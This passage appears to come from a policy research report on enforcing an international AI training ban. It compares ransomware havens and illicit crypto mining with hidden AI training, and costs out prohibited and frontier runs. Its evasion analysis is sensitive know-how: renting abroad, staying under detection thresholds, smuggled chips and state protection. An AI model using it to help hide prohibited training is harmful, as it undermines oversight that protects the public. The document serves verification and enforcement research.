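| August 2024 | Roman Seleznev | Convicted of hacking and payment-card fraud | About ten years |
| August 2024 | Vladislav Klyushin | Convicted over a $93 million scheme to trade on stolen company reports | Over three years |
| February 2025 | Alexander Vinnik | Pleaded guilty in a case involving billions of dollars in laundered cryptocurrency | Over seven years |
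| January 2026 | Daniil Kasatkin | Accused of negotiating ransoms; never tried | Less than seven months |

Russia released the French researcher Laurent Vinatier in return for Kasatkin. Vinnik had also faced a criminal case in Russia, but the authorities dropped it and freed him when he arrived.

Recorded Future argues that prisoner exchanges weaken deterrence for criminals with powerful connections. Seleznev's father sat in the Russian parliament, and Klyushin's company had contracts with the Kremlin. An ordinary affiliate has no such connections and can't count on being exchanged. Even Seleznev spent a decade in custody, so the prospect of an exchange reduces the risk of foreign travel but doesn't remove it. Kasatkin's return is a worse precedent, because he went home before any court had examined the evidence. Each exchange also gives Russia a reason to detain more foreigners to trade.

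The risk of arrest would probably matter more to AI researchers than to career criminals. Many researchers expect to attend conferences abroad and later work for foreign employers, and a warrant would prevent both.

### Did the takedowns reduce ransom payments?

Reported ransomware payments peaked in 2023 and then fell, while the number of victims on leak sites rose. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) draws on reports from American financial institutions. Chainalysis traces payments worldwide through cryptocurrency wallets, and its figures here come from Recorded Future and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Check Point counts the victims that gangs name on these sites.

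| Year | Incidents in FinCEN's data | Payments in FinCEN's data | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Leak-site victims, January to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,512 | About $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | – |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million | 977 |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million so far | 2,285 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 2,122 |

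The 2022 payment figure is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77 percent the following year. It is rough, because it brings the three-year total to about $2.45 billion, while FinCEN gives "more than $2.1 billion". Victim counts also differ by source. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 6,256 victims for the first half of 2026, a much higher rate than Check Point's.

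The reported 8 percent fall in ransomware payments in 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more of the gangs' wallets, and the 8 percent figure compares a first estimate for 2025 with a 2024 estimate that had already been raised. Its first estimate for 2023 was $1.1 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. The first estimate for 2025 was slightly higher than that, at $820 million, and Chainalysis expects the total to reach about $900 million.

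The fall in 2024 is better established, since both series show it. Police had disrupted the gang ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. These two gangs took about $650 million of the payments in FinCEN's three-year data, more than any other gangs. FinCEN notes that the decline followed the two operations, and the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) says only that it was "potentially due to" them.

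Incidents fell by only 2 percent that year, so the average payment per incident must have dropped, from roughly $730,000 to $500,000. That is consistent with the loss of two gangs that were good at extracting large sums. But ALPHV survived the police operation, and its leaders then closed it themselves and stole their partners' money. Large companies may also have become harder to extort. And payments can drop for a year and then recover, as they did when they fell in 2022 and rose again in 2023.

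The main rival explanation is that more victims are refusing to pay. A company with good backups can restore its files without the attackers' key. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, found that only 23 percent of them paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new low in the second quarter of 2026, with 15 percent paying when the attackers had only stolen data. Chainalysis attributes the decline partly to better incident response, tighter regulation and badly made malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

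The evidence on refusals to pay conflicts, though. Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had suffered attacks. Of those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 percent paid, close to the average of the past four years. Coveware sees only victims who hire it, and they may be better advised than most. Sophos's figure leaves out cases where attackers stole data without encrypting it, in which fewer victims pay.

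Some victims pay and tell nobody, and FinCEN learns only of payments that a financial institution notices and reports. If more victims hid their payments, the reported total would fall even if victims were paying as much as before.

The effects of police action and of victims' refusals to pay are also hard to separate, because police action can cause refusals. When investigators showed that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, they gave every later victim a reason not to pay. Comparing the gangs that police hit with similar gangs they left alone would exaggerate the benefit of a takedown, because affiliates move from the first group to the second and make the untouched gangs grow. The National Crime Agency's 73 percent figure avoids this problem, but only because it doesn't account for where the affiliates went.

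### Punishing the host

None of these tools hurts the host government much. FDD therefore proposes a formal American designation for "state sponsors of cybercrime", modelled on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. A 2024 Senate Intelligence Committee bill would have created a similar designation for countries that give ransomware gangs a safe haven.

The argument for such a list is that states keep protecting criminal gangs because they suffer few consequences for it. A designation would penalize the whole state for sheltering a few gangs, and could bring restrictions on aid, arms sales and trade. The United States would also not have to prove that officials ordered a particular attack, only that the state knowingly provided a haven.

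*Countering ransomware* (Handler, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) finds a precedent in the aircraft hijackings of 1968 to 1972, many of which ended in Cuba. It recommends pressure on haven states alongside better security and action against the gangs themselves. In 1973 Cuba agreed with the United States to prosecute or return hijackers, a few weeks after American airports had begun to screen all passengers. Hijackings fell sharply, but it is as hard to tell how much each measure contributed as it is with ransomware. Cuba also signed an agreement that bound both countries, rather than giving in to a penalty.

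The case against a designation is strongest for Russia, which has been under heavy sanctions since 2022 and has little American trade left to lose. A designation would have more force against a country such as Cambodia, which needs access to dollars. Russia could also respond by arresting a few minor figures, as it has before. A list that didn't separate complicit hosts from incapable ones would punish governments that need help. A designation is useful as a threat only if the host believes the United States will lift it once the gangs are gone, and American politicians may be reluctant to do that for a rival.

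### What survives a takedown

According to Check Point, police have repeatedly disrupted a gang only for its affiliates to scatter and surviving gangs to recruit them. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* for the third quarter of 2025 reports that RansomHub and then Qilin tried to attract LockBit's affiliates. The number of active groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in that quarter, then fell to 71 by early 2026 as the largest gangs took more of the business. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) cites a broader count of 146 groups in June.

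Takedowns, sanctions and arrests have made gangs harder to run, and they probably kept LockBit far below its former size for more than two years. They seldom end a gang while its leaders are safe at home. Disrupting a ransomware gang can still be worthwhile, because every attack the police prevent spares a victim. But a prohibited training run that raids and sanctions only delayed by six months would still produce the same model.

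## What does illicit cryptocurrency mining show about hiding large-scale computing?

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are a better guide to whether anyone could hide a building full of power-hungry chips than the havens of ransomware gangs and scam crews, because those groups use ordinary computers. The mines are warehouses, sheds and flats packed with specialized machines that run day and night for profit, and several governments have spent years trying to find them.

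Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger. To win, a machine has to find a number that produces a certain kind of result when put through a fixed formula, and the only way to find one is to guess. The winner currently receives 3.125 new bitcoins. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the winnings. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

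A known hashrate implies a minimum amount of electricity. FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026) reports that the newest machine from Canaan, a Chinese manufacturer, uses 12.8 joules for every trillion guesses. One EH/s therefore takes at least 12.8 megawatts, slightly less power than 10,000 H100 chips and their cooling would draw. Actual use is usually higher because many miners run older machines.

### China's ban

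In early 2020 China had 69.3 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to a University of Cambridge estimate quoted by Fortune (2021). The government banned mining in mid-2021, and the network's total hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June. Miners moved their machines abroad so quickly that the total had almost recovered by December.

Underground mining also appeared in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts China's reported share of Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021 and at 22 percent in September. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The centre thinks many miners had never stopped. They had probably spent the summer hiding their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route an internet connection through another country, and then grew confident enough to connect directly again.

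The map was vulnerable to this trick because it relies on internet addresses. Pools record the addresses from which miners connect and send the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance a total for each country. The centre's *Methodology* says that the participating pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and that most of them had started in China. The map also put 3 percent of world mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, though the centre knew of no meaningful mining in either. Miners who connect through a distant server lose a little income to the delay, so few normally do so. A ban gives them a reason to, which made the map least reliable under a ban.

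The map's data run only to January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, has published later estimates. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), these combine pool data with data on machine sales and the use of the machines' control software, so a VPN alone should distort them less. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China's share at 14.1 percent of the world total, or 145 EH/s. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts it at 12.2 percent, or 115 EH/s, by June 2026. Even with Canaan's newest machines, 115 EH/s would take about 1,470 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

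The ban therefore took away most of China's share of the industry, but a great deal of mining continued. China's underground miners now make twice as many guesses per second as the whole world did at the low point of June 2021, mostly because the machines have improved. An AI ban would face a similar problem if a hidden cluster of a given size could do more each year.

Bitcoin mining has rebounded in China despite a 2021 ban, and a shortage of police is unlikely to be the reason. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that miners have taken advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. Officials in a province with surplus power may see little reason to check who is buying it. When the authorities raided miners in Xinjiang in December 2025, China's hashrate fell only from 125 to 120 EH/s. ForkLog reports that experts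 linked the drop to the raids, but a falling Bitcoin price was driving miners out of business in most countries at the time, so the raids may not account for all of it.

### Iran's two kinds of miner

Iran licenses some cryptocurrency mines and searches for the rest. In 2021 its 50 licensed centres used 209 megawatts, but 85 percent of mining was unlicensed. Subsidized electricity makes mining very profitable. Coinlive's *Iran's Crypto Mining Crackdown Exposes A Nation Trapped* puts the cost of mining one bitcoin there at as low as $1,300, when a bitcoin sold for more than $100,000.

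By February 2025, Iran's state grid company, Tavanir, had confiscated 240,000 machines that drew about 800 megawatts. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* cites a Tavanir official's estimate that 700,000 more were still running and using 2,000 megawatts. If that estimate is right, years of searching had found about a quarter of the machines. The head of Tehran province's electricity distributor gave lower figures of 427,000 active machines and 1,400 megawatts, according to the Iranian news agency WANA.

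These estimates are hard to reconcile with the hashrate. Philpot estimates that Iran had only about 9 EH/s in early 2026. At that rate, Iranian machines would use 2,000 megawatts only if they needed about 17 times as much electricity per guess as Canaan's newest model. The hashrate estimate may be too low because many Iranian miners hide their location from the pools. Tavanir may also be exaggerating, since illegal miners are a convenient explanation for blackouts.

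The Iranian government used spies to look for mining machines in places ranging from homes to mosques, and in June 2026 it was still paying for tips, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). One mine lowered the voltage in the surrounding area, and residents' complaints led inspectors to it, as Iran International reports. Power company staff also stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines. Nearly all the electricity a mine uses turns into heat, which a thermal camera can detect from outside, but Iranian officials talk mostly about complaints, informers and load on the grid.

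Some of these sites were very small. In Tehran province, the authorities found 104 illegal farms averaging 14 machines and 32 kilowatts. About 20 H100s would draw roughly that much power, and the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster is only slightly lower, at 16. But finding some sites of that size is much easier than finding all of them.

Coinlive also mentions reports that mines tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, use electricity without paying for it. It names no sites, so the evidence is weak. But the state has a motive to protect some miners, because mining turns cheap energy into money that sanctions cannot easily block. If the reports are right, one part of the Iranian state is trying to shut down illegal miners while a more powerful part protects its own.

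Damage to the grid reduced cryptocurrency mining in Iran far more than the raids did. American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026 hit energy infrastructure as well as military targets, and Philpot reports that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s and stayed there.

Venezuela is a plainer case of a government exempting itself. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's hashrate rose that quarter from about 5 to 6 EH/s. According to a Venezuela specialist quoted by Philpot, the state runs the great majority of the country's mining and enforces the ban against private miners who use the residential grid. A government could apply an AI ban the same way, shutting down private clusters while keeping its own.

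### Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia for operators who register and follow the rules, according to The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power ministry*. The usual crime is stealing electricity. Nationwide News' *Illegal crypto mining costs TNB RM4.57b* reports that between 2020 and August 2025 investigators found 13,827 premises that had stolen power to mine bitcoin. The thefts cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or about $80,000 per site.

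A thief who bypasses the meter keeps the bill low, but the electricity still leaves the local substation. A utility can compare the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with what the meters there record, then search where the gap is large. *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (The Block, 2025) reports that Tenaga Nasional has turned to smart meters for this monitoring and keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects of stealing power.

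*Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police carried out 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026, seized 75,578 machines and made 629 arrests. They seized about 25 machines per raid but made only about one arrest for every five raids. A mine can run for long periods with nobody inside, so the police often have to work out who rented the building. At the 3.3 kilowatts per machine implied by Iran's seizures, the seized machines would have drawn about 250 megawatts if they had all run at once. Philpot's estimate of 6 EH/s for Malaysia in 2026 implies that mines there, including legal ones, still draw at least 77 megawatts.

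Malaysia seems willing to act against illicit mining but has trouble finding it. DW reports that anti-corruption investigators take part in the campaign, so the government may suspect that some miners have paid for protection. Their involvement doesn't prove this, and a simpler explanation for the low number of arrests is that the machines can run unattended.

In Kazakhstan, the first warning of large-scale mining was a nationwide electricity shortage. Miners leaving China raised the country's share of the world's hashrate to 18 percent by August 2021, and its total hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. The machines of 2021 needed more than 700 megawatts to produce that much, while today's best would need 350. Repeated power cuts followed that winter. The government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered mines, but let registered ones continue.

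By June 2026 mining in Kazakhstan had fallen to about 15 EH/s, which takes at least 190 megawatts. Philpot attributes the long decline to electricity rationing, compulsory sales of mined coins through an official financial centre, and action against illegal operators. The government has not turned against the whole industry, and has just signed a decree offering miners tax exemptions. Legal miners therefore have something to lose by going underground, unlike miners in China.

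### The Prince Group's mines

The United States accuses Chen Zhi, the founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, of running scam compounds, and he allegedly ran bitcoin mines as well. The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), filed to seize his bitcoins, describes two mining operations. Warp Data was registered in Laos and had a subsidiary in Texas. Lubian was a Chinese operation with sites in China and Iran, and for a time it was the sixth largest bitcoin miner in the world. Prince Group denies the accusations.

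Warp Data had a licence to mine. CoinDesk (2021) lists it, as "Wap Data Technology Laos", among six companies that Laos authorized to mine on a trial basis in September 2021, as miners were leaving China. Licences cost about $500,000, and miners also paid a tax of $1 million for every ten megawatts they used. Win Ko Ko Aung of the Bitcoin Policy Institute said in the Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos' Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025) that only people with government connections could get permits.

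According to the complaint, about 11,116 newly mined bitcoins went straight to one of Chen's wallets between late April and late December 2020. By a rough calculation, that was nearly 5 percent of all the bitcoin created during those eight months. The complaint gives no figures for electricity, but mining that many coins would have taken a few hundred megawatts. Other miners in the pool may have produced some of them.

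Mining gave the group a way to launder money. The public ledger records the past owners of stolen coins, but a newly mined coin has none. Prosecutors allege that the group paid for its mines with stolen money and received clean bitcoins in return. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) quotes Chen boasting that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". A shell company sent Warp Data more than $60 million between November 2022 and March 2023.

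American investigators became suspicious of Lubian's mining income because only 30 percent of the funds in its wallets came from new coins, compared with at least 80 to 90 percent for most mining operations. Some of the other deposits came from a cryptocurrency exchange in amounts and at times that closely matched payments from a mining pool, apparently to disguise them as mining income.

If the allegations are true, a criminal group financed industrial computing in four countries and got a government licence in at least one of them. It would have had the money, buildings and power-company contacts that an illegal AI developer would want. But it didn't need AI researchers or scarce chips, and there is no sign in the court papers that it had either.

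The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026* (2025) reports that miners' consumption had fallen from a peak of 500 megawatts to 150, and that the government was considering cutting off their power and giving it to other industries, including AI data centres. Philpot estimates that Laos still had 8 EH/s of mining capacity in June 2026, which would need at least 100 megawatts, so many miners evidently kept their supply.

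### How mining differs from training

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | On open sale; useless for AI | Scarce and expensive; the MIRI draft would track new ones from the factory |
| **Links between chips** | None needed, since each machine guesses alone | Very fast, since the chips constantly exchange results |
| **Layout** | Can be spread over hundreds of flats | Usually one building |
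| **Power cuts** | The miner loses only the guesses it would have made | The run stops, and the developer restarts it from the last saved copy |
| **Internet** | Little data, but regular contact with a pool | Much less contact once the training data is on site |
| **Staff** | Electricians and repairers | Engineers who can keep many chips working together for months |
| **Income** | From the first day | None until there is a model to use or sell |

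Most of these differences make training harder to hide than mining. A miner who expects a raid can divide the machines among friends' garages and lose very little, but a developer who did that with a training cluster would lose the fast links that make it useful. Miners can also tolerate a much less reliable electricity supply. According to FintecDaily, an investor told a Hong Kong conference that power in Ethiopia was at one point available for only about 23 percent of the day. A training run on that supply would take more than four times as long, even if every restart went perfectly.

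Raids should also hurt an AI developer more than a miner. Miners can replace confiscated machines on the open market, which helps explain why Iran could seize 240,000 machines while several hundred thousand others kept running. Under a working ban, a group that lost 100 AI chips would have to find a smuggler with 100 more. Inspectors would also have far fewer sites to find, because few people can run a large training job, while almost anyone can plug in a mining machine and start earning.

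Illicit mining suggests that electricity use can expose a hidden computing site, but less reliably when the operator pays for the power. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so many miners steal it, and Malaysia's utility looks for the theft. An AI developer has less reason to steal, because power is cheap compared with the chips. Running a hundred H100s for four months would use about 440,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $44,000 at ten cents each, while the chips would cost about $3 million at the 2025 price. If the developer paid its bills, a search for stolen power would find nothing. The utility would have to look for unusually steady use instead, and the 150 kilowatts these chips would draw is not much for a factory. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts, which would be much harder to pass off as something else.

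State or military protection would shield AI computing in the same way it shields cryptocurrency mining. A grid company can trace an electrical load to a building, but it can't switch off a mine that soldiers are guarding. In Venezuela, the state owns the machines that do most of the mining, so it doesn't need to detect them. Better sensors would make little difference in such places unless someone there was willing to act on the readings.

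Old cryptocurrency mines could also become AI sites, because their land and power connections would be useful for training even though their machines would not. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and FintecDaily reports that Chinese miners abroad are also converting their sites. Nearly all of this is ordinary business, but under an AI ban, inspectors would have good reason to visit former mines, especially where the owner had the kind of political connections that Laos's licence holders reportedly needed.

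Outsiders would also know less about hidden training than they do about hidden mining. Miners report their results to a pool, and their earnings appear on a public ledger, so researchers can estimate how much mining survives even in a country that forbids it. Those estimates are rough, but within months they showed that China's ban had not fully worked. Training produces no such public record, and a foreign government might have no sign that a ban was failing until someone used the finished model.

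## Could a group in a haven train a prohibited or a frontier model?

A group with a thousand smuggled chips could exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft in about a month. Matching the largest models of 2026 would take between a hundred and a thousand times as much computing. Either training run would break the ban, but a haven that could shelter the smaller one might not be able to shelter the larger one.

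### Where the limit and the frontier lie

The limit on training varies between draft agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set such a limit. The MIRI draft has the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. Another prohibits runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the other two prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP but require a licence from 10^25. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore be 500 times the MIRI draft's limit, but legal with a licence under the two most permissive drafts.

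It is harder to say how much computing a frontier model takes, because companies usually keep their training figures secret. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that some of these models set new records.

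Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since "most" allows exceptions. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculating that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. A reasonable range for frontier models is therefore 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

### What the runs would cost

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, but training uses perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip 2.5 billion seconds, or roughly 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would need 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate twelve days for the same run because they assume slightly better efficiency and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

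The table applies the same calculation to larger and smaller runs. It assumes one kilowatt per chip, which matches Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, though cooling in a hot country could add another 50%. The purchase price of $30,000 per H100 is the mid-2025 figure in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It. The rent of $2.50 per chip-hour is an assumption.

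| Training run | Chips and time | Power | Price of the chips | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (the MIRI draft's limit for post-training) | 100 for 29 days | 0.1 MW | $3 million | $170,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's main limit) | 1,000 for 29 days | 1 MW | $30 million | $1.7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (more than most Claude models of 2026) | 20,000 for 145 days | 20 MW | $600 million | $170 million |
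| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 100,000 for 145 days | 100 MW | $3 billion | $870 million |
| 10^27 FLOP (speculative figure for Claude Mythos) | 200,000 for 145 days | 200 MW | $6 billion | $1.7 billion |

These sums roughly match published estimates. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

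A frontier developer also pays for many runs that never become products, because its researchers have to test ideas before committing to a large run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Much of that presumably went on serving customers, which a group in hiding would not have to do, but reaching the frontier still costs more than renting the compute for one successful run.

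### Who could pay

Few criminals could afford a frontier training run. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2025, slightly less than the cost of renting the computing power for one run on the scale of Grok 4.

Chen Zhi, the founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, is the exception. The bitcoins that American prosecutors claim from him were worth about $15 billion, enough to buy nearly half a million H100s at 2025 prices, but he would also have needed a data centre to run them. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings and power supply. At that rate, Chen's bitcoins would have paid for a site of 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven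 weeks.

Buying chips with the money would have been harder than it might seem, because a seller able to deliver hundreds of thousands of them would have had to accept billions of dollars in bitcoin from a man whom Chinese courts were already linking to illegal gambling. And $15 billion would cover only four and a half months of Anthropic's computing bill.

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs much less. A large ransomware gang, a scam syndicate or any of several thousand very rich people could afford the thirty million dollars for chips, plus a building and staff.

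### Where the chips would come from

Enough chips are already unaccounted for to supply a prohibited run many times over. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to their corporate owners. Much of the rest belongs to Chinese firms and smaller companies that investigators could probably identify. That would leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner, and a prohibited run needs only a thousand.

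Smugglers have moved enough chips to matter even for training a frontier model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia despite American export controls, enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price. But the buyers were presumably spread across a very large economy, and a single customer in Karen State who wanted 100,000 chips would attract far more attention.

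If a ban cut off new supplies, smugglers would have to draw on the existing stock of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, so governments would have far more chips to find if they adopted a ban in 2029 than if they did so now. About 72 percent of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and 10 percent to China. Most havens would therefore have to import their chips, and inspectors could concentrate on the borders.

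A group could also rent chips abroad and keep only its people in the haven, much as ransomware gangs keep their servers in Western Europe. This is the cheapest way to break the MIRI limit, at under $2 million on the figures above. It would work only if the data centre's owner failed to notice or did not care. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would make computing providers verify their customers' identities, and only the MIRI draft would restrict the use of members' data centres by customers in non-member states. If the MIRI draft's inspections of declared data centres were effective, a renter would need an undeclared one, whose owner would also need a haven.

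### Power, repairs and people

Power is a minor obstacle for a thousand chips and a serious one for a hundred thousand. The smaller site would draw about as much as a medium-sized factory and could run on generators. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that generators for 10,000 of the most advanced chips would burn about one tank truck of diesel a day, or two or three if the cooling were inefficient. A site with 100,000 chips would need ten times as many trucks, so it would have to use a power line, which satellites could see. A militia that buys its electricity from a neighbouring country could not provide one, but a host government could. Laos supplied its cryptocurrency miners with 500 megawatts at their peak, more than any run in the table needs.

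Splitting a large training run across many small sites would reduce the power each site draws, but chips at different sites would lose the fast links between them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that other countries would be highly likely to discover an evader who tried this.

Parts fail during a long training run. Lawful operators can call the manufacturer, but a group using smuggled chips would have to stock spares in advance and employ people able to fit them. A small team could manage the repairs for a thousand chips, but with a hundred thousand, something would need fixing almost all the time. Each delivery of parts would also give customs officers or informers another chance to find the site.

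A shortage of skilled researchers is probably the tightest constraint on training a frontier model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, and *If Anyone Builds It* puts the number able to improve AI algorithms in the hundreds or low thousands. A training run just over 10^24 FLOP requires much less from its researchers, because they could follow methods other developers have published. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two capable models that anyone can download, took only about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

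Published methods may not be enough to train a frontier model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A group without Anthropic's unpublished techniques might need several times 10^26 FLOP to match a model that Anthropic trained with less. To train as efficiently, it would have to hire someone who knew those techniques, steal them or work them out for itself.

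Scam bosses rely partly on forced labour, which would work badly for training a model. A supervisor can read a captive scammer's messages and see whether money comes in. But a captive engineer could spoil a training run in ways that only another engineer would notice, and the supervisor might not find out for months.

### The danger of theft

A cluster is also very tempting to steal. Scam compounds contain cheap phones and computers, so a militia makes more money by collecting rent from them than by looting them. A thousand H100s would be worth $30 million at 2025 prices, and probably much more under a ban that cut off new supplies. The MNDAA's casino raids in Kokang show that armed groups in the region will take risks for a similar prize.

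The landlord might not need to use force. Before the chips arrive, the developer can choose among several havens and bargain over the rent. Once the chips are running, moving them would mean stopping work and smuggling them again, so the landlord could demand more rent or a copy of the model. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Lawful investors deal with it through contracts and courts, but neither would help here.

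This danger grows with the size of the project. The smaller run might be over in a month, before the host had worked out what it was worth. A site for 100,000 chips would take much longer to build, and the run itself would then take nearly five months. Protectors also change their minds, as they did with Chen and the Kokang families. A government might give up the rent from an AI developer and hand the developer over to win American or Chinese goodwill.

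Other countries could still face a threat after the group's chips were stolen. The thieves might sell the chips to someone else who wanted to train a model. The original group could also escape with a saved copy of its unfinished model, which would fit on a few hard drives, and resume training if it found more chips.

### Why criminals have little reason to train

Ordinary criminals would gain little from training their own model, because they can use models that other people have trained. Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors* that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform nearly all human programmers. Companies can refuse service to customers they catch misusing a model, but they can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built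 working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Renting the hardware for one training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost as much as 1,700 such attacks.

A syndicate that wanted a model suited to its business would probably start from an open-weight one. Post-training can add a good deal to such a model. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning, which follows the main training run, is the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. In Kaplan's figures, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the main training run, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The MIRI draft therefore caps further training at 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred chips could reach in a month. Teaching a model to write scam messages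 in Thai would take far less, so most criminals could get what they wanted without breaking the ban.

The more likely users of a haven are people whose purpose is to train a model. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI organizations, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. He describes the established organizations as generally law-abiding. They would also have a lot to lose, because their staff have families, savings and careers in countries that would enforce the ban, and every government knows about the buildings that hold their chips. Scher expects the rogue researchers to progress slowly, if at all.

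Inspectors should worry about a group made up of a few dozen employees who leave a company when the ban closes its main business and a rich backer who pays for the chips. The former employees would bring the skills that criminals lack. Some might be motivated by money and others by conviction, since *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some prominent researchers and executives have said the destruction of humanity would be acceptable for the sake of progress. Chinese bitcoin miners and Philippine gambling operators moved abroad when their governments turned against them, although they could find countries where their business was still legal.

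Such a group would have its best chance before a ban took effect, while buying and exporting chips was still lawful in many places. It would probably want a government as its host, rather than the kind of militia that shelters scam bosses. A militia can keep the police out, but a government can offer a power line, let shipments through customs without questions and protect the group from rival gunmen. The government might want the model in return, which would make the project hard to distinguish from a secret state programme.

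### What outsiders could see

Satellite imagery would probably reveal a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not one with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, a data centre usually needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones.

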